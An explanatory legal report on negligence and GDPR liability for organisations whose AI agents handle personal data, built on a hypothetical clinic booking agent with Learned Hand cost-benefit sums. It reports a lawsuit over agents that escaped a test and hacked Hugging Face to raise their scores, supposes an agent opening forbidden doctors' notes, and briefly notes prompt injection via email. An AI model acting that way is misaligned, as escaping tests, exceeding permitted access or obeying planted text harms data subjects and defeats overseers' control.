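# Reasonable care in deploying AI agents that handle personal data

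## What AI agents do with personal data, and what the law means by reasonable care

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools such as email, browsers and databases. Organisations use agents to answer customers, book appointments and update records. Much of that work involves personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Two bodies of law apply to an organisation whose agent mishandles such data. Under negligence law, it may have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Data protection law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires it to have safeguards appropriate to the risk, whether or not anyone comes to harm. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

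Agentic AI has no legal definition, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), loosely defines it as a system that joins a language model to other tools and can probably take in varied inputs, plan, act and learn. Berrick (2025) traces the idea to the 1950s in *Minding Mindful Machines*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, and notes that its broadest sense includes even an automatic email reply. An automatic reply follows fixed rules, but with recent systems the user sets a task and neither the user nor the designer specifies how to do it.

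Large companies have adopted agents fastest. In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) found that more than half of the organisations it surveyed had deployed agents, though an organisation can deploy an agent without scaling it. A small medical practice is more like the firms with fewer than ten staff that the UK's Office for National Statistics surveyed in June 2026, of which 28% used AI of any kind.

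Organisations may be becoming less willing to leave agents unsupervised. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reported that 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% a month earlier. Such a large drop in one month could partly reflect who answered, and the question was about software, not personal data.

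### One email through a clinic's agent

Suppose a small medical clinic has an agent that answers patients' emails and books appointments. It has access to the clinic's mailbox and patient records, and nobody checks its replies before they go out. One Monday night a patient, Joan Pryce, writes that she cannot come on Thursday morning because her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy until noon. She asks for an afternoon appointment instead, and asks the clinic to copy the confirmation to her daughter, who drives her.

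The agent's software first assembles a prompt, which is the text that the language model receives. The prompt contains the clinic's standing instructions, Pryce's email, probably the older messages quoted beneath it, and anything relevant the agent has stored from earlier work. If the clinic rents its model as an online service, as a small practice probably would, the software sends all of this to another company, including details of Pryce's health and her daughter's address, before the agent checks the calendar. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection regulator, describes an agent's calls to internet services as "de facto partial outputs". They happen midway through the job and go to someone other than the user, so both the user and the organisation can easily overlook them.

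The email carries a second risk because anyone can write to a clinic. An outsider could send a message containing instructions for the agent, and the agent might follow them. This kind of attack is called prompt injection.

The model then plans to identify the patient, find her booking, look for a free afternoon, move the appointment and reply. Nobody at the clinic wrote that sequence, and on another night the model might add a step, such as reading the doctor's notes to see whether dizziness calls for an earlier visit. That step might be helpful, or it might intrude on notes that a booking clerk should not open.

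Now the agent searches the records for "Pryce" and finds two patients. If it picks the wrong one, every later step will use the wrong patient's data. The AEPD calls these compounding errors, and gives the example of an agent that sends a badly built query to a database, receives incomplete data, treats them as complete and acts on the false conclusion. Even with the right patient, the agent may open ten years of history when it needs only a date and a phone number. It may also see more than it needs in the calendar, because a day's appointment list names everyone else who is seeing the doctor. In a similar example from the AEPD, someone who wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list can download the whole list or ask the organiser. The clinic's agent could likewise ask the booking system which afternoon slots are free and receive times without names. This is data minimisation,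 the rule that an organisation should process no more personal data than its purpose requires.

By this point the agent is also storing information. A language model has no memory of its own, so developers add one. Short-term memory holds what the agent needs for the current task. Long-term memory, which lasts between sessions, can hold facts about a person ("Pryce: afternoons only, dizzy on tablets"), past cases that the agent reuses as examples, and working rules it has revised. The clinic could keep all of this in one store and let the agent pick out what is relevant, or divide it by task, case and user. With a single store, a note about one Pryce can appear in a reply to the other. A false note does damage for longer than a false sentence in one email because an error in memory can affect many later decisions, as people consulted by the ICO pointed out.

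Personal data is also stored in logs, which are easily forgotten. A log is a time-stamped record of what an agent received, accessed, decided and did. The clinic can use it to reconstruct a mistake, but it may also contain the text of every patient's email. Berrick notes that such action logs may count as personal data. The AEPD adds that a model used for several of an organisation's tasks can accumulate prompts from all of them, which makes a leak from that model worse, particularly when an outside company runs it.

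To move the appointment, the agent calls a tool, in this case the booking system, and fills in its fields. Under "reason for change" it may write "dizzy on blood pressure medication", which reception staff can then read and which the clinic's text-message supplier may receive with the reminder. The agent also needs a login to the booking system. If the clinic lent it the practice manager's account to save time, the agent can reach whatever the manager can, including staff pay.

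Finally, the agent replies. It may send the email to the wrong Pryce, or quote the whole thread beneath a two-line confirmation. The copy to the daughter is harder to judge. Pryce asked for it, so sending her the new time is presumably fine, but sending her the sentence about tablets may not be. A human receptionist would probably hesitate over that sentence without being told to.

### Controller, processor, deployer and developer

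European data protection law assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how personal data are processed. In the example, the clinic is the controller because it chose to have patients' emails answered and chose an agent to do it. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. If a software company runs the agent for the clinic on its own servers, that company is a processor, and a model provider that receives the prompts in order to serve the clinic is generally one too.

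The terms deployer and developer distinguish who uses the technology from who makes it. The clinic is the deployer because it uses the agent for its own purposes. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. A developer is often a processor as well, but not always. If the clinic ran everything on its own machines and sent no data to the developer, the developer would have no part in processing Pryce's data. If a supplier kept patients' emails to train its next model, it would be using them for a purpose it had chosen itself, and would ordinarily become a controller for that use.

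Because an agent contacts many services, the clinic has to work out the role of each one separately. In the AEPD's examples, a service that tells the agent a pharmacy's opening hours, and cannot link the request to anyone, has no role under data protection law. An insurer that receives treatment costs from a health facility under an insurance contract is a controller in its own right, just as it would be if a clerk had sent the figures. The AEPD generally advises picturing a human assistant or an outside agency doing the same job with the same data, settling who is responsible for what, and only then asking what the agent changes. This is good advice because it cuts through what the AEPD calls the "technological fog" around the word "agent".

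The agent itself holds none of these roles. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI, says that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information.

### Negligence, and duties that apply before any harm

A claimant in negligence must prove four things. The first is that the defendant owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in their position. The second is that the defendant breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the level of care required in the circumstances. Courts set this standard partly by weighing the risk against the burden of avoiding it. The third is that the breach caused the harm, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The fourth is that the claimant suffered a kind of damage that the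 law recognises. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of that general kind, matters to several of these elements.

Suppose the agent sends Joan Pryce's medication list to the other Pryce, who works with her and tells other people what it says. The clinic's duty to take care with its patients' records is hard to dispute. Most of the argument would be about breach, meaning whether a reasonable clinic would have given the agent the full record or let it send attachments without a person checking them. On causation, Joan must show that the missing precaution would have stopped the email. Her claim may still fail for lack of damage, because English courts do not normally treat upset or embarrassment as damage in negligence unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. If the other Pryce had deleted the message unread, Joan would have nothing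 to sue over, however careless the clinic had been.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored group of senior lawyers, published a Legal Statement on how these long-standing rules apply in English law to unintended harm caused by AI. The Taskforce concluded that existing law can largely cope without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is guidance and does not bind courts, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. It covers private law claims, which one party brings against another, rather than a regulator's power to enforce the rules.

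Data protection duties apply before a negligence claim is possible, from the moment the clinic switches the agent on and in some cases earlier. The ICO expects an organisation to have a clear purpose for the information its agent uses, to tell people that purpose, and to protect the information with "appropriate measures", the GDPR's term for technical and organisational security suited to the risk. If the deployment is likely to put people at high risk, the organisation must first carry out an impact assessment, a written analysis of those risks. It also needs a reason for giving the agent access to information, and the ICO does not accept "it might be useful in the future" as one. A regulator that finds the clinic has neglected these duties can order it to change or stop what it is doing, and can fine it, without having to show that any patient lost anything.

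The AEPD draws the distinction in a footnote. It says that recording all of a person's communications is certain to affect that person's rights, and that doing so without a lawful ground is itself a breach of the rules. A leak of the recordings would be an additional impact, which may or may not occur. Similarly, an agent that reads complete medical histories to move appointments could put the clinic in breach on its first day, even if it sent every email to the right address. The clinic could not be liable in negligence, however, until something went wrong.

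The two standards overlap. Both depend on circumstances, and a defendant will find it awkward to explain why it skipped a precaution that a regulator regards as basic. But in England a breach of data protection law does not by itself prove negligence, and a court could find that the clinic took reasonable care even if a regulator would criticise it on the same facts.

### Why agents strain both

The most familiar difficulty is deciding how much access to give an agent. Berrick observes that agents, like human assistants, may be most valuable where the data are most sensitive, as with email, calendars and health decisions. Some of those the ICO consulted wanted users to grant access gradually, as a system proved reliable, while others preferred to grant more at the start because context improves results. The ICO accepts that too little access limits what agents can do, but expects organisations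 to control that access. It likens this to least privilege, the practice of giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The risk grows with the number of connected systems. The AEPD warns that an attacker who takes control of an agent with wide permissions in one system can use it to get into the others.

Text from strangers makes that access more dangerous. A conventional booking form accepts only a date and a name, but the clinic's agent has to read whatever patients write, and the same model that reads the message also directs the tools. If an attacker exploits this, the clinic will argue in a negligence claim that the attacker caused the harm. That argument is weaker under the GDPR, because a major purpose of its security duties is to protect data from outsiders.

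The hardest problem is that agents choose their own steps. The Taskforce's draft statement defined AI by its autonomy. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains this as an unpredictable relationship between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. All three make a claimant's task harder. Pryce may be unable to find out why the agent attached the list, or to show that a different setting would have prevented it. The Law Gazette reported a warning from Taskforce members that "liability gaps" may emerge over proof of causation when autonomous systems make decisions. Autonomy also makes agents harder to test. The AEPD explains that a delay in one service's response can send an agent down a different path, so a clinic that gets a perfect reply to a test email on Friday may get a different reply to the same email on Monday. Data protection law also requires the clinic to state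 its purposes in advance, which is difficult when the agent may find new uses for the data as it works. The ICO worries that organisations will respond by writing purposes so broad that they cover anything.

An agent's unpredictability does not in itself excuse its deployer. The AEPD attributes the problem to particular implementations that lack adequate control over sources, services, versions and memory, rather than to agents themselves, though it concedes that this control is harder to maintain in a complex system. That may be a little optimistic about language models, but the legal point doesn't depend on it. The ICO says that developers and deployers lack full control over what an agent does, but still control whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The clinic could not have known that its agent would attach a medication list that Monday, but it knew the agent could open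 every record and email anyone, because it had set the agent up that way.

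## Who owes the duty of care, and to whom

In its January 2026 report, the ICO rejects the argument, which it expects some organisations to make, that a deployer is not responsible for actions it never told its agent to take. The regulator does not think that agents will have consciousness or intent within the next two to five years. It adds that deployers can often configure what an agent may do and see, for instance by letting it spend up to a limit and making it ask permission above that. The report is not binding, and the law firm Covington notes on its blog, Inside Privacy, that the ICO describes it as neither guidance nor a set of formal expectations. But deployers' responsibility hardly depends on the report, because the UK GDPR places its duties on people and organisations.

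### Autonomy as a defence

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A clinic in Sacramento could not answer Joan Pryce's claim by saying that the agent attached her medication list of its own accord. But the section expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The clinic could still argue that no reasonable clinic would have foreseen the attachment, that the missing precaution would have made no difference, or that its software supplier was at fault.

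It is unclear how much this changes. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system's behaviour, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still present. A defendant can probably still offer testimony that an agent did something nobody had predicted, since that is evidence about foreseeability, provided the testimony does not treat the agent's autonomy as a complete answer. The same analysis found no defendant that had won with the barred argument. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

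On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LASST alleges a breach of California's computer crime statute, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, as the news site Bot Mutiny reported in *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It does not allege negligence. LASST cites section 1714.46 to forestall the defense that the agents, not the company, did the hacking, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. It seeks an injunction but no damages. OpenAI accepts that the incident was serious but calls the suit "completely without merit", according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin,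 2026). California filed its own suit over the hack on 16 November, as The Straits Times reported in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Section 1714.46 may not help LASST much. The computer crime statute requires knowledge, and removing a defence does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew. LASST appears to have anticipated this, since it also alleges that employees or officers caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The section also applies where AI has allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and the harm LASST claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. A patient suing a clinic in negligence would be in a stronger position, because she would not have to prove that anyone knew what the agent was doing, and the harm would be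 her own.

### Answering for someone else's act

Organisations blamed their software, contractors and staff long before agents existed. The best-known ruling on blaming software is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that passengers could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required passengers to request it before travel. The tribunal held that the airline owed users of the chatbot a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded C$650.88 in damages.

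Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot", without explaining why. In the passage that Low (2024) reproduced in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, the tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The case is famous for that claim, and the California Senate's analysts, quoting a BBC article, attribute it to the airline, but Air Canada may never have put it that way. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. This is a sensible answer to a complaint about wrong information, but it is less helpful for a system that opens files and sends emails. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in an earlier message under the same title, thought the analysis rather superficial. Air Canada had offered no evidence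 about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal had little reason to consider what precautions would have been enough.

The EU's Court of Justice has considered a contractor's acts in a case that the law firm Fieldfisher recounts in its podcast *Bytesize Legal Updates*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lithuania's public health centre asked a software company to build an app for monitoring people exposed to the virus. The app went live and collected data, but the centre never completed the purchase. The Lithuanian regulator fined the centre €12,000 and the company €3,000. The centre argued that it had not authorised the app's release and that the company was the controller. The company said it was only a processor.

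In *Case C-683/21* (2023), the CJEU held that an organisation which commissions an app, and helps decide why and how it will process data, can be the controller even if it handles no data itself and never agreed to the app's release. It can avoid that role by expressly objecting before the release. The court also held that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does. According to the summary in the *Official Journal of the European Union* (2024), this does not apply if the processor used the data for its own purposes, departed from the arrangements the controller had set, or acted in a way the controller could not reasonably be thought to have consented to. The judgment never mentions AI, yet Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads it as the court's first treatment of responsibility for AI tools. That reading is generous, but the court's focus on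 who commissioned the system also applies to agents.

Controllers have fewer defences against compensation claims. In C-741/21, decided in April 2024, a German legal database company called juris had kept sending marketing to a lawyer who had objected to it. The company said that an employee had not followed its procedure for handling objections. The Court of Justice held that this was not enough. Under the GDPR, a controller escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, and it must make sure that its staff apply its instructions correctly. The right to compensation would lose much of its force if a controller could escape liability simply by blaming a disobedient employee.

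The most helpful precedent for a deployer is *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2020. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. While passing payroll data to the company's external auditor as part of his job, he secretly copied the records of almost 100,000 colleagues, then put them online. Thousands of them sued. Their claim in the Supreme Court rested on vicarious liability, the rule that an employer must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. The court found for Morrisons because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta, not doing the company's business, even though his job had given him the opportunity. The trial judge had already rejected the argument that Morrisons' own failings caused the leak.

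### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the clinic's instructions forbid the agent to open doctors' notes. The agent opens them anyway because Pryce mentioned dizziness, then quotes them in a reply to a different person named Pryce. The clinic would like a court to treat the agent like Skelton, the Morrisons employee who leaked payroll data, and find the clinic not vicariously liable.

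The comparison with Skelton fails because the Supreme Court's decision depended on his purpose, and the agent had no purpose apart from its job. It opened the notes while trying to move an appointment, so it was doing the clinic's business, though badly. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to get data that would raise their scores on OpenAI's test, according to LASST's complaint. These agents resemble an overzealous employee more than a vengeful one. A prompt injection attack is a harder case because the agent then serves an outsider's ends, but it is still more like a receptionist deceived by a con artist than one with a grudge.

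Pryce also faces a more basic difficulty, because vicarious liability requires a wrong committed by a person, and an AI agent cannot commit one. If a human receptionist had carelessly sent out the notes, the clinic would be liable even if it had trained and supervised the receptionist faultlessly. With an agent, Pryce must show that someone was careless in choosing it, setting it up or supervising it. A clinic that replaces its receptionist with an agent may therefore become harder to sue in negligence. This uncomfortable result is one reason for the proposals to reassign liability.

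The contractor exceptions in C-683/21 do not fit much better, because they apply where a separate organisation has departed from what the controller arranged. If the software company altered the agent so that it copied patients' emails into a training set, the clinic could fairly say that it never agreed to that. But if the agent did not follow an instruction in its prompt, the company running it may still have done what the contract required. The position is less clear if an unannounced model update changes the agent's behaviour, and would probably depend on what the contract allowed.

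For a GDPR compensation claim, C-741/21 is the closest match. The ruling concerns people who work under a controller's authority, so it does not apply directly to an AI agent, but its reasoning applies with more force. An employer may be surprised when a trained employee ignores a rule, but anyone who deploys a language model should know that it sometimes fails to follow written instructions. The clinic would therefore have to show more than the sentence in the prompt. Its position would be much stronger if it had given the agent a login that could not open doctors' notes. In negligence, the approach in *Moffatt* works better than any comparison with staff. It treats the software as part of the defendant's own operation, so the question is whether the defendant took reasonable care with it.

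### Developer, deployer and user

The clinic need not bear all of this alone. The ICO expects suppliers to have good governance in place before selling their agents and to ensure that the systems suit the customers and the tasks. Its main concern was the public, who are unlikely to know how to maintain an agent's controls without help, but a practice with six staff and no IT department is in a similar position. However, a developer that never handles patients' data is neither controller nor processor. A patient would therefore have to rely on negligence or product liability against it, and the clinic on its contract. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, itself a developer, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

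A fair division of responsibility would depend on who controlled whatever failed. The developer decides how the model responds to instructions hidden in an email, which permissions the product requests by default, and what customers are told about known weaknesses. The clinic decides which records the agent can open and whether anyone reads its replies before they are sent. If the developer advertised the product as safe for medical records while knowing that a single malicious email could take it over, much of the fault lies with the developer. Most of it lies with the clinic if the developer warned customers to restrict access and the clinic let the agent use the practice manager's account.

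In English negligence, an organisation that picks a competent independent contractor is not generally liable for the contractor's carelessness. Exceptions include some duties that hospitals owe to patients in their care, and a patient might argue that record-keeping should be one of them. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a patient can recover the full amount from any controller or processor responsible for the damage, and the one that pays can then claim the others' shares. A processor is liable only if it broke the duties that the GDPR places on processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. Most patients will find it easier to claim against the clinic, since it is the organisation they know.

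The user may be someone else, such as a receptionist who connects a personal AI assistant to the clinic's mailbox to get through a backlog, without telling anyone. The ICO worries that staff who try out agents in their daily work can soon be processing personal data in ways that nobody planned or is overseeing. The clinic could still be fined. SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* explains that a company answers for anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, even if its management did not know. But the regulator must show that the infringement was intentional or negligent, which would be easier if the clinic had no policy on staff using their own agents.

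Roles become less clear when the agent chooses which outside services to use. Suppose a patient writes to a clinic in Polish, and the clinic's agent pastes the message into a free online translation service whose terms allow it to keep the text. The service is arguably the clinic's processor when it translates the message, though without the written contract that the GDPR requires, and it is a controller when it keeps the text to improve its product. The clinic is probably responsible for the disclosure even though nobody there selected the service, because it decided that an agent would answer patients and left the agent free to send their messages anywhere. The clinic might even be a joint controller with the service if the two had together shaped why and how the data was processed, even without a formal agreement.

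Two agents can also exchange messages. If Pryce's own assistant writes to the clinic on her behalf, the clinic's agent replies to a system run by a company that the clinic may never have heard of, and the reply may contain health data. The ICO warns of a "compound loss of privacy" when agents interact across systems whose owners take different approaches to security and openness. This could happen even if each owner took sensible precautions within its own system. The clinic can at least control what its agent puts in the reply.

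### People who never chose the agent

The clinic's duty of care to Joan Pryce is the easiest to establish. The clinic now also has her daughter's address, although the daughter has never dealt with it. Patients' emails may also describe a brother's drinking or a colleague's infection. The GDPR protects all of these people, whether or not they have a relationship with the controller.

Negligence is narrower, because courts ask whether harm to the claimant was foreseeable and whether the relationship with the defendant was close enough, and they extend the duty to new situations cautiously. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers had taken a customer's details from an electronics retailer. The High Court in London struck out the customer's negligence claim, partly because it saw no need for a duty of care where data protection legislation already imposed duties. Pryce could argue that a doctor's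 relationship with a patient is much closer than a shop's with a customer. The brother's argument would be far weaker, even though the email might contain more about him than about the patient who wrote it.

People in the brother's position may not know that an agent has read about them. The ICO calls this "invisible processing" and warns that it can prevent people from exercising their rights. The clinic can tell patients, on its website and in its first reply, that software reads the mailbox. When it gets a person's details from someone else and uses them to contact that person, the GDPR requires it to provide privacy information no later than the first message. The copy of the appointment confirmation sent to Pryce's daughter should therefore include a privacy notice or a link to one.

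Personal assistants are harder to deal with, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission recently acknowledged. The commission is the lead EU supervisor for many global technology companies. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, it observed that when people connect an agent to their email or direct messages, those who write to them probably do not know that the agent exists or might process their data. Several companies had planned to train AI models on material that agents extracted from private messages. The commission told them that this would breach the GDPR and secured their commitment not to do it. Several also made commitments about health data and other specially protected categories.

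Those commitments concern only training, so they do not stop an assistant from reading a stranger's message to carry out a task for its user. The commission has said only that it will keep assessing other data protection issues that agents raise. The GDPR often does not apply to the assistant's user either, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the assistant, so a correspondent with a complaint would normally have to direct it to that company, after finding out that an assistant was involved and whose it was.

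## Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the risk

A clinic that owes its patients a duty of care does not have to take every possible precaution. Few judges would expect it to have two people read every outgoing email, or to switch the agent off. American lawyers often describe the line between reasonable and careless conduct with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. English courts weigh much the same factors, usually without the formula.

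In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour in New York Harbor. The lines gave way and the barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before the lines gave way, and invented a story to explain his absence. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss.

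He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Expected harm is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $20,000 is an expected harm of $200, so a precaution that removes the risk for $100 is worth taking.

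Hand used the formula to explain why no general rule could determine when a barge needs an attendant, and he put no figures into it. The danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and the burden includes the attendant's loss of freedom, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

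### A version for data security

Hand's formula sets the cost of a precaution against the whole of the risk, as if the precaution would remove it. Few security measures do that. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), a proposal from an American legal research institute, instead compares the added cost of a safeguard with the reduction in risk:

B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

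B is the burden, P is the probability of harm and H is its magnitude. The subscript 1 marks the safeguards the organisation had at the time, and 2 marks those it would have had with the alternative or addition under discussion. The left side is therefore the extra burden, and the right side is the expected harm avoided. If the extra burden is less than the expected harm avoided, the organisation's security was unreasonable.

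The burden of a safeguard includes staff time, interruptions to business, worse service for customers and any new danger it creates. For example, encrypting traffic between two computers protects the data but can also hide an attack. Both the burden and the risk include effects on everyone, not only on the organisation and the person suing it. An organisation is responsible only for risks it knew about, or could reasonably have known about, at the time. It cannot excuse itself simply by saying it could not afford the safeguard, although the loss of a valuable service would count as part of the burden. A company could fail the test even if the missing safeguards would have put it out of business.

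One worked example concerns an imaginary start-up that holds mortgage data on about 20 million borrowers. The company learns of a flaw in its software and schedules the repair for six months later. Before then, an attacker steals data and publishes it. The claimant's expert estimates that an immediate repair would have cut the chance of harmful misuse from 12.2% to 1.7%. With total harm put at $740,000, a $5,000 repair would have reduced expected harm by $77,700. The company replies that an immediate repair also had a 59% chance of taking its service offline for two days, at $35,000 a day, which adds an expected $41,300 to the cost. The total of $46,300 is still below $77,700, so the company loses. The example is useful mainly because it lets the defendant count disruption to its customers as a cost. Its figure for harm is strangely low, at less than four cents for each borrower on the company's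 books.

### The clinic's figures

We can apply the same test to the clinic's agent, using invented figures. The clinic holds records on 40,000 past and present patients, and a leak of all the records would do €150 of harm to each patient, or €6 million in total. If nobody checks the agent's messages, the chance of such a leak is 2% a year, perhaps because a malicious email tricks the agent into sending the records out. Having a member of staff approve every outgoing message would reduce the chance to 0.5% and cost €60,000 a year, mostly in wages.

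Expected harm without approval: 2% × €6,000,000 = €120,000 a year

Expected harm with approval: 0.5% × €6,000,000 = €30,000 a year

Expected harm avoided: €90,000 a year

The extra burden of €60,000 is less than the €90,000 of harm that approval would avoid, so the test requires approval. If approval had cost €100,000, Hand's simpler formula, which omits the subtraction, would still have required it because the cost is less than the original €120,000. The clinic would then have spent €100,000 to avoid €90,000 of harm.

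Suppose the clinic could buy a filter that scans approved messages for health data before they leave. It costs €50,000 a year and would cut the remaining chance of a full leak from 0.5% to 0.4%. That lowers the expected loss by 0.1% of €6 million, or €6,000, so the clinic can reasonably decline.

A change in the probability estimates alone could reverse the result for human approval. If both probabilities were really half as large as the clinic estimated, approval would cut the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.25%. The expected loss would fall by 0.75% of €6 million, or €45,000, and the test would no longer require the clinic to spend €60,000 on approval.

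These sums cover only a leak of every record, but the agent is much more likely to send Joan Pryce's medication list to the other Pryce. A person approving messages would catch some of those mistakes, which strengthens the case for approval. But approval would also make a patient who writes on Monday night wait until Tuesday for an answer. The sums omit that delay, which is part of the burden under the Sedona test.

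### How the GDPR's test compares

The GDPR's security rule, *Article 32 Security of processing*, uses similar factors. Controllers and processors must choose measures that give "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must consider the costs of implementation, which correspond to B, and the likelihood and severity of the risk, which correspond to P and H. They must also consider the state of the art (roughly, what protection is currently available) and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, is even closer to Hand's formula because it relates the cost of a measure to the risks and the kind of data at stake.

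Article 32 makes cost one of several considerations. It does not excuse a controller just because a measure costs more than the harm it would prevent. Courts judge case by case whether the measures were appropriate.

The two tests also count different harms. The Sedona test includes only harm for which the local law provides a remedy. English negligence law does not normally compensate distress, so if €120 of each patient's €150 were distress, only €30 would remain. Approval would then save €18,000 a year, and the clinic could leave approval out. Article 32 covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", a much broader phrase. A clinic that based its security budget on negligence law alone could leave out most of what a data protection regulator cares about.

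Regulators also give cost less weight than Hand did. The EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, interprets the same words, "cost of implementation", in its guidelines on Article 25, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems. Controllers must take into account the cost and resources needed to put all the data protection principles into effect and maintain them. *EDPB Guidelines on Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a summary by the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, states that those costs "should be planned and expended". Cost is therefore more something to budget for than a reason to do nothing. The guidelines don't exempt small practices, but they accept that a cheap measure can work as well as an expensive one. For example, it may cost very little to have the booking system give the agent open appointment times without patients' names.

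### What other organisations do

The clinic may say that nobody else checks their agent's emails either. Hand had dealt with a similar argument fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey. Each tug lost a barge and its cargo. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter in the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only radios were their masters' own sets, which did not work.

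The court held the tugs' owner liable even though only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it gave the crew warnings they could not get any other way. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Otherwise, the companies in an industry could lower their own legal duty by all being careless.

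Hand found that the towing trade had no custom on radios, because some tugs had them and others did not, although lawyers quote that passage as though he had overruled a custom. Since some operators had thought radios necessary, he was content to say that they were right and the rest "too slack". This makes the case a closer match for AI agents than the usual reading suggests, because their deployers also disagree about how much to leave unsupervised. If other clinics read replies before sending them, the clinic cannot rely on a settled practice of sending them unread. But a patient should not win merely by pointing to one cautious clinic, since Hand also relied on the radio's low price and obvious usefulness.

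Where a custom does exist, The Sedona Conference would give it more weight against a defendant than for one. An organisation that ignored a customary safeguard would have to justify doing so, for instance by showing that the custom was foolish, that its own risks were smaller, or that it had an equally effective alternative. An organisation that followed the custom could offer that as evidence of care, but the court could still find that the whole industry had fallen behind. A practice becomes a custom only when it is general and well known, so a list of recommendations that few clinics follow would not qualify. Article 32 treats approved codes of conduct and certification schemes in a similar way. In the UK version, following one is "a means of demonstrating" compliance but does not guarantee it.

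### When nobody knows the failure rate

Hand came to doubt that anyone could do these calculations. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), a case about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that statistics on the probability of an accident are never available. He called attempts to calculate the required care "illusory" and thought they served at most to show which factor would decide a case.

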